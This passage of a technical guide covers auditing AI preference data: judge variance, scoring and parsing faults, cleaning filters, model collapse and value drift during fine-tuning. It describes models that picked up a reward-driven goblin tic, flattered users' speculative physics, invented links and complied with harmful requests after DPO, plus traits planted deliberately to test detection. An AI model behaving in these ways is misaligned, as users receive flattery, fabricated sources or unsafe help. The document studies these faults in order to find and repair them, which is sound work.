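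The second term contains no *N*, so adding items can't reduce it. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a dataset's answers mention danger to other people, and judges differ in overall strictness by a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which makes the judge variance 36. Suppose also that the item variance is 1,600 and the item-by-judge variance is 900, ignoring wording.

| Judges | Items | Total judgments | Judge term | Other terms | Standard error, in points |
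|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 36.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

With a single judge, increasing the number of items from 500 to 5,000 hardly improves the estimate, while splitting the same 5,000 judgments among ten judges more than halves the standard error. An auditor who used one judge and ignored the judge term would report a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 items and 0.7 with 5,000, although the true standard error would barely change.

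Messing applied the method to 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, each consisting of a prompt and a model's response. Differences among the three judges made up 43.8 percent of the variance in the average safety score. Differences between items within a hazard category made up 20.8 percent, interactions between item and judge 16.7 percent, interactions between wording and judge 12.4 percent, and wording by itself less than 0.5 percent. Messing projected that moving from one judge and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5 percent.

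In this study and one on political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small, so the real ones were about two to three times as large. In simulations with votes from Chatbot Arena, conventional 95 percent intervals from one judge and one wording contained the reference value reasonably often at 100 comparisons, but only 78 percent of the time at 2,000, because the larger sample only narrowed the interval around that judge's result.

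These calculations measure reliability but can't establish whether the judges are correct, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share. On six of the seven sets of graded ratings in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, every AI judge in the main group gave lower average scores than the human raters did.

### A procedure for the audit

Suppose the family-advice dataset has 60,000 pairs that one AI judge labelled. An auditor could proceed as follows:

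1. Draw 400 pairs at random, remove any model names, and have the original judge label each pair in both orders, using the original instructions. Count how often the verdict changes and which position gains. When a verdict depends on the order, the developer can record a tie instead of deleting the pair.
2. Have four or five other judges label the same pairs with two or three wordings of the instructions. The judges should come from different model families, include both frontier and open-weight models, and have no known relation to the generators. Estimate the variance components, and spend any remaining budget where they project the largest gain.
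3. Get trusted labels for all 400 pairs without showing anyone the AI verdicts. Experts can settle the licensing rules and the safety policy, while people from the target population judge the rest. Sending them only the pairs on which the AI judges disagree would miss the errors that all the judges share.
4. Have a second group of equally qualified people label the same pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use this step to estimate how much error comes from the ambiguity of the task. If the second group departs from the trusted labels on 15 percent of pairs and the AI judge on 24 percent, much of the judge's disagreement may reflect questions on which careful people also differ.
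5. Check the direction of the disagreements. If the judge departs from the trusted labels on 96 pairs, and wrongly picks the gentler response in 72 of them and the blunter one in 24, it overstates the preference for gentleness by 48/400, or 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. An even split would leave that overall share unchanged, although the 96 labels would still be wrong.

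## Checking how the data were cleaned, scored and reused

Even when a judge picks the right response, the training file can list the other one as chosen. Scripts read, sort, delete and reformat the records between the judge's reply and the first training step, and any errors introduced there are processing errors. They are among the easiest errors to find, because anyone with the raw output can rerun each script and count the rows before and after it.

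### From the judge's reply to the training file

Suppose an AI judge has rated two responses to the question about the 81-year-old father. A script called a parser then extracts the ratings, and it depends on the layout of the judge's text. One parser by the data-labelling company Argilla splits the reply at a fixed heading, reads the next two lines as the rating and the rationale, and keeps only the text between the first and second colon on each line. If the judge writes "Rationale: One serious flaw: it invents a road test", the file records only "One serious flaw". A rating written as "4/5" instead of "4" stops the script with an error, which is less harmful because somebody will notice.

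Later steps have typical faults of their own:

| Step | Typical fault | How it shows | Count before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The script misreads or loses a score | Scores pile up at one value | Replies in, against scores out plus logged failures |
| Pairing | The worse response becomes the chosen one | Scores contradict the written critiques | Pairs whose chosen response has the higher raw score |
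| Tie rule | Equal responses get an arbitrary winner or disappear | The first response wins most ties | Ties in, against ties kept and dropped, by topic |
| Filtering | Good answers on difficult topics disappear | Topic shares change | Rows in each topic |
| Deduplication | The script deletes different answers to one prompt, or keeps one of two contradictory labels | Every prompt has exactly one answer | Distinct prompts and distinct answers |
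| Merging | Sources overlap, use different scales or have different targets | One source's labels clash with the rest | Rows from each source |
| Chat formatting | The script assigns a turn to the wrong speaker | Answers contain users' questions | Turns for each speaker |
| Truncation | A length limit cuts off endings | Many rows have exactly the maximum length | Rows at the limit, by topic |

Totals can mislead. If a filter deletes 900 good rows and a merger adds 900 duplicates, the total doesn't change, so each record needs an identifier that stays with it through every step. Auditors should also read the text of truncated records. If an answer about the father mentions the licensing authority only in its last paragraph, a length limit can remove the safety advice and leave the sympathy, and the model will learn to stop before giving the advice.

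### The scoring fault in UltraFeedback

GPT-4, the AI judge for UltraFeedback, rated separate aspects of a response and also gave an overall score with a written critique (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). Developers of the Zephyr model used the overall score to decide which response to label as chosen.

While browsing the highest-scoring responses, Argilla's staff found some with a perfect 10 and a very negative critique. According to dvsrepo's (2023) bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, scores of 1 or less had become high scores, often 10. To find the rest, a colleague ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier and flagged about 1,800 high scores with negative critiques. The classifier also made mistakes, rating one critique 99 percent positive although it included the words "you provided no output".

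Argilla estimated that about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3 percent of the dataset, were problematic. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a fault in under 1 percent of the scores spoiled 3 percent of the pairs. Picking the highest-scored response concentrates this kind of error, because a bad response with a false 10 is nearly always chosen.

Argilla's immediate repair was to ignore the overall score and average the ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. This changed the chosen response in about half of cases. The fault explains only a small part of these changes, so the repair mostly replaced one measure of quality with another. Notus, a model trained on the new pairs with the same recipe as Zephyr, scored 91.4 percent on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, compared with Zephyr's 90.6 percent and 7.34. These differences are too small to show which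 measure was better, and Argilla called that an open question.

UltraFeedback also had a merging fault. It included prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so Argilla warned that both models' scores on that test were probably inaccurate. An auditor should search a merged dataset for prompts from any test the developer plans to use.

### Turning ratings into pairs

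The rule for combining ratings can reverse a label even when the code has no bugs. Suppose one response about the father gets 5 for helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following but 2 for truthfulness, because it gets the licensing rules wrong, while another gets 4 for everything. The first response ranks higher if the developer averages the ratings, 4.25 to 4, but the second ranks higher if the developer compares the lowest ratings. If the target requires correct licensing rules, averaging produces the wrong label even though every rating is correct.

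A single verdict also hides conflicts between aspects. In ratings collected by Ali and colleagues, people called 20.8 percent of the emotionally aware responses toxic. Training on both aspects raised emotional awareness about as much as training on emotional awareness alone (0.084 versus 0.083), but reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone (0.159 versus 0.243).

*Helpful or Safe?* rescores 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to test which values the dataset's preference labels favour. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen response higher in 73.0 and 74.6 percent of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety judgments did so in only 45.2 percent. None of UltraFeedback's four ratings measures safety, so developers training a model to follow a safety policy shouldn't rely on these labels. Many random pairs raise no safety question, and a safety score would order those almost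 arbitrarily, so the 45.2 percent doesn't mean that the chosen response is usually the more dangerous one.

Averaging across annotators loses information in the same way. Five annotators who all give a response 3 produce the same mean as five who give it 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that HelpSteer2 originally included only such means and later added the individual ratings, which let a developer distinguish indifference from disagreement.

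The tie rule, which discards pairs whose scores are too close, can affect more rows than any bug. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 7,387 pairs in UltraFeedback, or about 12 percent, had scores that differed by less than 0.5. About half of all pairs differed by less than 1. Raising the minimum difference from 0.5 to 1 would therefore discard about half the dataset instead of 12 percent. An audit should report the threshold and how many pairs were discarded from each topic.

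### Curating five open datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. A Llama model labelled every pair by task type, difficulty, prompt quality, language and safety. A separate reward model then scored both responses. In the four datasets other than Code-Preference-Pairs, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs.

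The reward model therefore disagrees with 20 to 30 percent of the labels, but some of those disagreements must be the model's mistakes. Disagreement is also likely when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. Trusted judges should review a sample of the disputed pairs before anyone calls the labels errors.

Djuhera and colleagues used their annotations to build a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept pairs with good prompts whose chosen response had the higher reward, dropped those with low-scoring chosen responses, and removed duplicates. The resulting 170,000 pairs raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks only slightly, and its score for following instructions fell. The filter had removed useful examples of information seeking and reasoning. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning whose prompts were merely average, produced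 the final version:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 72.5 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 80.4 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 79.4 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 81.1 | 62.1 |

The final mixture was 30 percent smaller than TuluDPO and had a higher average score on all eight models tested. It is less clear how much the first filter distorted the mix of tasks. The filter reduced the share of information seeking to 28.5 percent, but Djuhera and colleagues give the original share in TuluDPO as 38 percent in one place and 48.6 percent in another, so the drop was either about 10 points or about 20.

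The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they can't show whether training on UltraMix would lead to better advice about the father. Nearly any filter of this kind also builds the scorer's values into the data. UltraMix keeps only pairs where the reward model agrees with the label, so a minority preference that the reward model scores low is unlikely to be kept.

### What cleaning methods remove

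Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Some methods use an AI judge or reward models to find suspect labels, and others select for properties such as complex prompts. After cleaning, they trained Llama 3 8B on each version and had a reward model that had taken no part in the cleaning score its responses:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
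|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than swapping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the removed HelpSteer2 pairs and found many vague prompts and bare greetings, where neither response deserved to be preferred. Swapping the labels doesn't help when both responses suggest something harmful, either. It worked for Movva and colleagues on LMArena's refusal pairs because they had identified a specific error and knew its direction.

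On UltraFeedback, only 3 of the 13 cleaning methods raised the average reward, although all 13 had a "win-tie rate" above 50 percent. That rate counts ties as successes, so even a method with no effect would exceed 50 percent. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20 to 30 percent of a dataset, but with one of their methods the average reward on UltraFeedback fell steadily as they removed more, from 3.99 at 10 percent to 3.73 at 40 percent.

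They also acknowledge that their benchmark can't count how many removed labels were wrong. An auditor can estimate this by rechecking random samples of the rows a filter removed and the rows it kept. Suppose a filter removes 12,000 of 60,000 pairs, and trusted judges find errors in 90 of 200 removed pairs and 16 of 200 retained ones. The filter then removed about 5,400 errors and 6,600 correct labels, and missed about 3,800 errors. If most of the correct labels it removed concern contested family questions, the cleaned dataset may be further from its target than the original.

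Difficulty filters are especially hard to justify as simple cleaning. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and measured difficulty by how poorly the models predicted the labels in the other half. Dropping the hardest pairs raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO. Swapping the labels of the hardest 40 percent didn't help, so label errors were not the main reason those pairs hurt training. Larger models could also benefit from more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep was 64 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model.

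Yet *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps between the two responses' implicit rewards, which are largely the pairs that Gao and colleagues would drop. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with small score differences harmed DPO, but that SFT on the chosen responses from those pairs still improved the model. A developer who has deleted such pairs can't try this, so it is safer to mark them and keep them in the raw file.

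Filtering out annotators can remove minority views. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods of identifying spammers from their labels. They used two datasets whose makers had already identified spammers through other quality checks (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other). Removing under 5 percent of annotators was safest. Beyond that, all three methods moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators.

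Most spammers in these datasets looked like everyone else, and the recognizable ones gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas the detection methods tend to assume that spammers answer at random. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than an honest dissenter does. A cautious filter that removes five percent of the 123 people removes only six, so most of the 19 spammers stay in the data. Attention checks and timing records are better evidence for removing the rest.

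Majority voting can discard dissenting ratings even when no annotator is removed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) links majority labels to overconfident models on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Each post had three annotators, so the losing vote could have been a misreading, and the extension to reward models is only a hypothesis. Ali and colleagues provide more direct evidence for language models. In their experiment, keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than taking a majority vote did.

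### How goblins got into the training data

The effects of a faulty score can persist after the score is gone if a developer trains on the results. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its output asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but the increases didn't look alarming at the time.

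The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that "goblin" mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all "goblin" mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent in that style as elsewhere.

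The instruction explained some of this, but the reward also contributed. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. This was a measurement error, because a score meant to measure playfulness was partly measuring mentions of creatures.

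OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instruction as in samples with it. The habit had therefore begun to spread through reinforcement learning before anyone reused the outputs.

The habit had another route into the model, because OpenAI used outputs from reinforcement learning as SFT data. This made the model even more likely to repeat it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and the investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This fits OpenAI's account of the loop, but the company reports no experiment that trained the same model with and without the reused examples, so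 it is unclear how much each route contributed.

The two faults need different repairs. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward alone would have left the old examples in the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage the habit.

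A word filter can also remove good data. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so deleting every row with that word would have removed ordinary questions about frogs. Simple counts can reveal a verbal tic, unlike the hidden traits that pass through lists of numbers. An auditor can rank all words by how much more often they appear in model-written answers than in human answers to similar prompts, without having to guess words like "goblin" in advance. For each suspicious word, the auditor can then compare the scores of answers with and without it on the same task, as OpenAI did.

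### Training on a model's own output

"Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety when models train on text from earlier models over several rounds, and rare material disappears first. Suppose 0.1 percent of a model's answers take a traditional view of family duty, and a developer samples 2,100 answers for the next round. The sample has a 12 percent chance of containing no such answer. If it contains none, a model that learned only from that sample and copied its proportions could never produce one.

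In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when each round of training uses only synthetic data. They also estimated a maximum amount of synthetic data below which a developer who mixes in real data can avoid collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) distinguishes developers who replace the old data in each round from those who keep the original human data and every later batch.

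Accumulating data avoided collapse in the language-model experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Because accumulation also makes the dataset larger, the study included a comparison in which new synthetic data replaced the earlier data but the dataset grew at the same rate. These experiments concern general language modelling. The theory can be applied to fine-tuning more safely than the numerical results can, because a fine-tuned model starts from a base model that already encodes far more information than the fine-tuning data contain.

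*Break Step* (2026) is closer to ordinary SFT. In each round, a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters writes continuations of 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of them, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on those. All the models' wording became less varied, so restarting from the base model each round doesn't prevent narrowing. Two StableLM models were among the fastest to lose variety, and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest. The runs reused the same random seed in every round, so this ranking might change with a new seed each round.

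Curation can push the data in one direction even when the samples are large. Suppose half of the original answers about elderly drivers are gentle and half blunt, and a filter passes 90 percent of gentle answers and 80 percent of blunt ones. If each model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the share of gentle answers depends on what the developer does with the old data:

| Training data in each round | Gentle answers after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
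|---|---|---|
| Only the latest filtered answers | 76% | 91% |
| The original answers and every filtered batch, in equal amounts | 56% | 58% |
| 80 percent latest filtered answers, 20 percent original answers | 60% | 61% |

Accumulation greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because every new batch is slightly gentler than the accumulated data. Keeping a fixed share of original answers stops the drift at about 61 percent, which is still 11 points from the target, so the developer also has to correct the filter.

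Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied the harder case in which users select the outputs and their preferences change with the model. When training relied entirely on selected synthetic data, small initial advantages grew until one kind of output dominated. With enough reference data added, training reached the same stable outcome from any starting point. The developer chooses that reference data, so it needs the same audit as the rest of the dataset.

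## Finding which errors change the values a model learns

An audit of the family-advice dataset might find false statements in 6 percent of its answers, labels that tend to favour the gentler response, and a filter that deleted contested questions. Repairing all of these faults costs money, and some may hardly affect the trained model. To decide what to repair first, the developer needs to know which faults change the model's trained values. These are the considerations the model favours in its answers after fine-tuning, as measured by a stated test.

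### Linking a fault to a change in the model

The easiest check is to run the same test on several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose the model recommends involving the licensing authority in 30 percent of its answers about unsafe drivers after SFT and in 12 percent after DPO. The change happened during DPO, but the comparison doesn't show which preference pairs caused it or whether any other set of pairs would have had the same effect.

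An auditor can also use the data to predict how the model will change before training it. If chosen responses mention the authority less often than rejected ones, the model should learn to mention it less. One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers predict changes in many behaviours and check how well the predictions match the measured changes. Even a close match can have another explanation. If the chosen responses are also shorter, the model might mention the authority less only because it has learned to write less.

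The most convincing evidence comes from repairing one fault, training again from the same checkpoint and comparing the results. Suppose the developer removes 5,000 of the 60,000 pairs because their labels look wrong. This also makes the dataset smaller, so the developer needs to train another model without 5,000 random pairs for comparison. If mentions of the authority recover to 25 percent after the targeted removal and to 13 percent after the random one, the suspect pairs account for about 12 of the 18 points lost. Each repair requires a training run, and measuring how much the results vary by chance requires more. Outsiders can run these comparisons only if the developer publishes its checkpoints and data. Ai2, the institute that makes the open Olmo models, gives this as a reason for opening the whole pipeline.

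### When refusals pass for values

All of this evidence depends on the value test, which refusals can distort. Suppose a test has 200 questions that set other people's safety against somebody's freedom, and on 60 of them a refusal counts as choosing safety. The model refuses 50 of those 60 after SFT and 20 after DPO. When it answers, it favours safety half the time, both before and after DPO.

| | Refusals, counted as safety | Answers that favour safety | Safety score |
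|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 50 | 75 of 150 | 62.5% |
| After DPO | 20 | 90 of 180 | 55.0% |

The score falls by 7.5 points only because the model refuses less often. Its weighting of safety against freedom is unchanged, but a reader could mistake the drop for the model giving safety less weight. An auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately and recalculate each value score from the answered questions alone. Because the two models answered different questions, it is better still to compare them only on questions that both answered.

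### Large shifts during SFT

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. They took 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and family values. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic and measured drift as the change in the average:

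$$\text{drift}_s = v_s(\text{later checkpoint}) - v_s(\text{earlier checkpoint})$$

Here *s* is one of the three stances, and *v<sub>s</sub>* is its average probability. If the average probability of the neutral stance on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, its drift is 0.38.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat raised the smallest Llama's neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of that change came within the first 9 percent of training steps. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral stance by only 0.01 and its supportive stance by 0.15. The same contrast appeared on other topics. Nobody built either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's answers carried over the neutral habits of GPT-3.5, the model they say produced them.

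For an auditor, this is a measurement error in the answers if the target is something other than neutrality. But the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the generator, because WildChat and Alpaca also have different prompts.

### Small shifts from ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model). They report "minimal to no value drift". On immigration, UltraFeedback raised the supportive stance of the Llama model by 0.02 with DPO, 0.11 with PPO and 0.18 with SimPO. "Minimal" is a little too strong for some of the other results, since SimPO raised the supportive stance on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had changed any stance on immigration in that model.

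Their explanation is that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets take nearly the same stances, so a label says little about which stance to prefer. To test it, they had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supporting responses as chosen and another with the labels reversed. These are the changes in the chosen stance for the Llama model that had first trained on WildChat:

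| Topic | DPO, support chosen | DPO, oppose chosen | PPO, support chosen | PPO, oppose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Family and relationship values | +0.21 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

DPO can therefore change a model's stance greatly when the two responses in each pair take different stances. On family values, however, training on opposing responses raised the opposing stance by 0.20 and the supportive one by 0.18, so it mostly taught the model to take a side.

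PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and Bhatia and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. They also report a PPO shift of 0.37 toward opposing immigration for the Llama model first trained on Alpaca. The same magnitudes appear in a second table, so one of the tables may be a copying error.

A stance is only a rough measure of a value. Someone who opposes an immigration policy because of its cost and someone who opposes it on cultural grounds get the same score, as the researchers acknowledge.

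### Safety values that fell during DPO

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels found a larger role for preference data. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

A fuller account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test, which uses 43,960 requests that each force an implicit choice between two of 265 values. An AI judge scores how strongly the answer favours each value, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these pairwise results into a ranking. Values such as trauma responsiveness count as safe, unlike values such as luxury and goal orientation. The ranking changed most in the main SFT stage and in DPO. It changed least during the final reinforcement learning, perhaps because Ai2 rewarded only tasks with checkable answers at that stage.

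Sun and colleagues also tried to predict, without training a model, how DPO would change its values. They used the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while it reads a text. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the real ones, where 1 would mean the same order. A random 1 percent of a dataset gave similar predictions, so sampling error matters little for values that appear throughout a dataset.

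*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls its predictions overall "somewhat inconclusive". Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and the method had probably detected just that. Changes on a second test, designed to avoid refusals, still correlated with refusal, though less.

In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so training on it was predicted to make Olmo safer, but it made Olmo less safe. The suggested reason is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than Olmo's own answers to the same prompts. An auditor who compares the chosen responses only with the rejected ones would miss this, and should also compare them with the model's own answers to a sample of the prompts before training.

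Another experiment trained Olmo on 16,000 of its DPO pairs and then on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The reversed labels changed the model's values more than the original labels did, and moved them toward safety. SFT had already pushed the model in that direction, so the damage from a given number of wrong labels can depend on what the model learned before.

### Why the studies disagree

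The datasets differ in how the two responses in a pair contrast. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two responses seldom disagree about immigration or abortion. According to the RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, Ai2 built the Olmo 3 pairs to contrast in quality by making sure the pool included responses from weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one. If the judge tended to score refusals lowest, the rejected responses would also have been refusals more often than the chosen ones.

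A small experiment suggests that contrast matters for safety behaviour. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports that DPO on 5,406 filtered, contrasting pairs made a Llama model safer than DPO on the larger set they came from. *Value dynamics* describes a similar pattern in a model that repeatedly trains on whichever of its own answers a judge selects. Two measurements from the first round predicted a value's final level: how much the candidate answers varied and how strongly the judge's choices correlated with the value.

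The tests also differ, because Bhatia and colleagues asked for opinions on public issues, whereas the Olmo test includes requests that a model can refuse. A model that refuses less would lose safety values on the Olmo test but might show little change in its opinions. The two sets of results may still agree in one respect, since preference optimization seems to have made both kinds of model less reticent. In all nine UltraFeedback results that Bhatia and colleagues list, covering three topics and three algorithms, the neutral stance fell by 0.05 to 0.24.

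In other tests of Olmo models, behavior changed during both stages. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) presents conflicts between social roles and classifies the value behind the model's decision. In family conflicts, OLMo 2 relied on benevolence in 37 percent of cases before fine-tuning, 64 percent after SFT and 83 percent in the finished model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares Olmo 3's sycophancy at each checkpoint with that of the finished model. On one measure, the similarity was 0.15 before fine-tuning, 0.46 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO.

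The claim that SFT determines a model's values therefore holds mainly when the preference data has little contrast on those values. Running the stance test and the Olmo test on the same checkpoints would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

### Predicting what a real preference dataset will teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did for human feedback, but trained it on the internal activations of the model they were going to fine-tune. They grouped related features into clusters and identified which features are more common in chosen than in rejected responses, both across all pairs and separately for each type of prompt.

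They then trained a Llama model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The first kind of prediction explained 90 percent of the variation in how much feature clusters changed (an R² of 0.9), and the second explained 58 percent. Predictions for particular prompts are harder because many prompt types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data. That is around 260 pairs per type, since Dolci has about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a company page about the same research.

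The researchers obtained the 90 percent figure using prompts from Dolci itself, and they measured predictions and outcomes with the same features. The result shows that DPO moves a model toward what distinguishes the chosen responses in its data, but not that an auditor could forecast the answers to new kinds of question equally well.

The analysis did reveal behaviours that the dataset's makers presumably didn't want:

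- Many chosen responses complied with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. After DPO, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests, and they also refused fewer harmless ones.
- On prompts asking for help with sensitive subjects, the model began to add many more links, and almost all of them were invented.
- The model flattered users who proposed speculative physics theories. General sycophancy tests showed hardly any change, so a developer relying on those would have missed it.

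Goodfire, where the research took place, is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells, so it has an interest in the method looking good. The paper still reports many of the method's weaknesses.

To test the approach on a known fault, the researchers planted traits in the training data. They altered the examples for 5 percent of the prompts, in both the SFT and the DPO data, so that the answers were, for example, overconfident or full of goblins. The goblins were a reference to a habit OpenAI had found in its own models. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions, which shows that a fault in a small share of the training data can affect a much larger share of answers.

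Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *The model organism lottery* shows that the training method strongly and unpredictably affects how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour. Adding the behaviour in a separate final step often makes it easier to detect than mixing it into the original training. Bhalla and colleagues mixed theirs in, which makes their check more realistic, but a goblin is still much easier to detect than a slight preference for one side in family disputes.

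### Repairs that only partly work

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. Data filtering removes the examples, or individual words, that teach an unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model learns to link it to the instruction, which is absent later. Activation steering adjusts the model's activations during training. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty from the reward:

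$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here *s* measures how strongly a response shows the behaviour and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If a response with several invented links has a reward of 2.0 and a link score *s* of 1.5, a *λ* of 0.4 lowers its reward to 1.4. A better response without links may then have the higher reward.

All four repairs reduced the planted traits, although removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness. For safeguards, reward shaping was the only repair that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. For behaviours tied to particular prompts, such as flattery about physics, the best repair helped on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for invented links. Even after that repair, the model invented more links than it had before DPO.

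The repairs were only partial for two reasons. Behaviours overlap, so training against bold text also changed how often the model used tables and emojis. A fault can also exist in more than one dataset. The researchers filtered one kind of unwanted fan fiction out of the DPO data, yet DPO still made the model more willing to write it. They later found a larger group of such examples in the SFT data.

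### Three repairs of one dataset

An experiment on the older OLMo 2 comes closest to comparing error sources. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. To trace the cause, researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently and averaged the differences in activations. They ranked all 378,000 DPO pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses resembled that average. Then they repaired the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint:

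| Repair | Component it addresses | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | Any fault in those pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | Measurement error in the labels | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 generators | Choice of generators | 84% |

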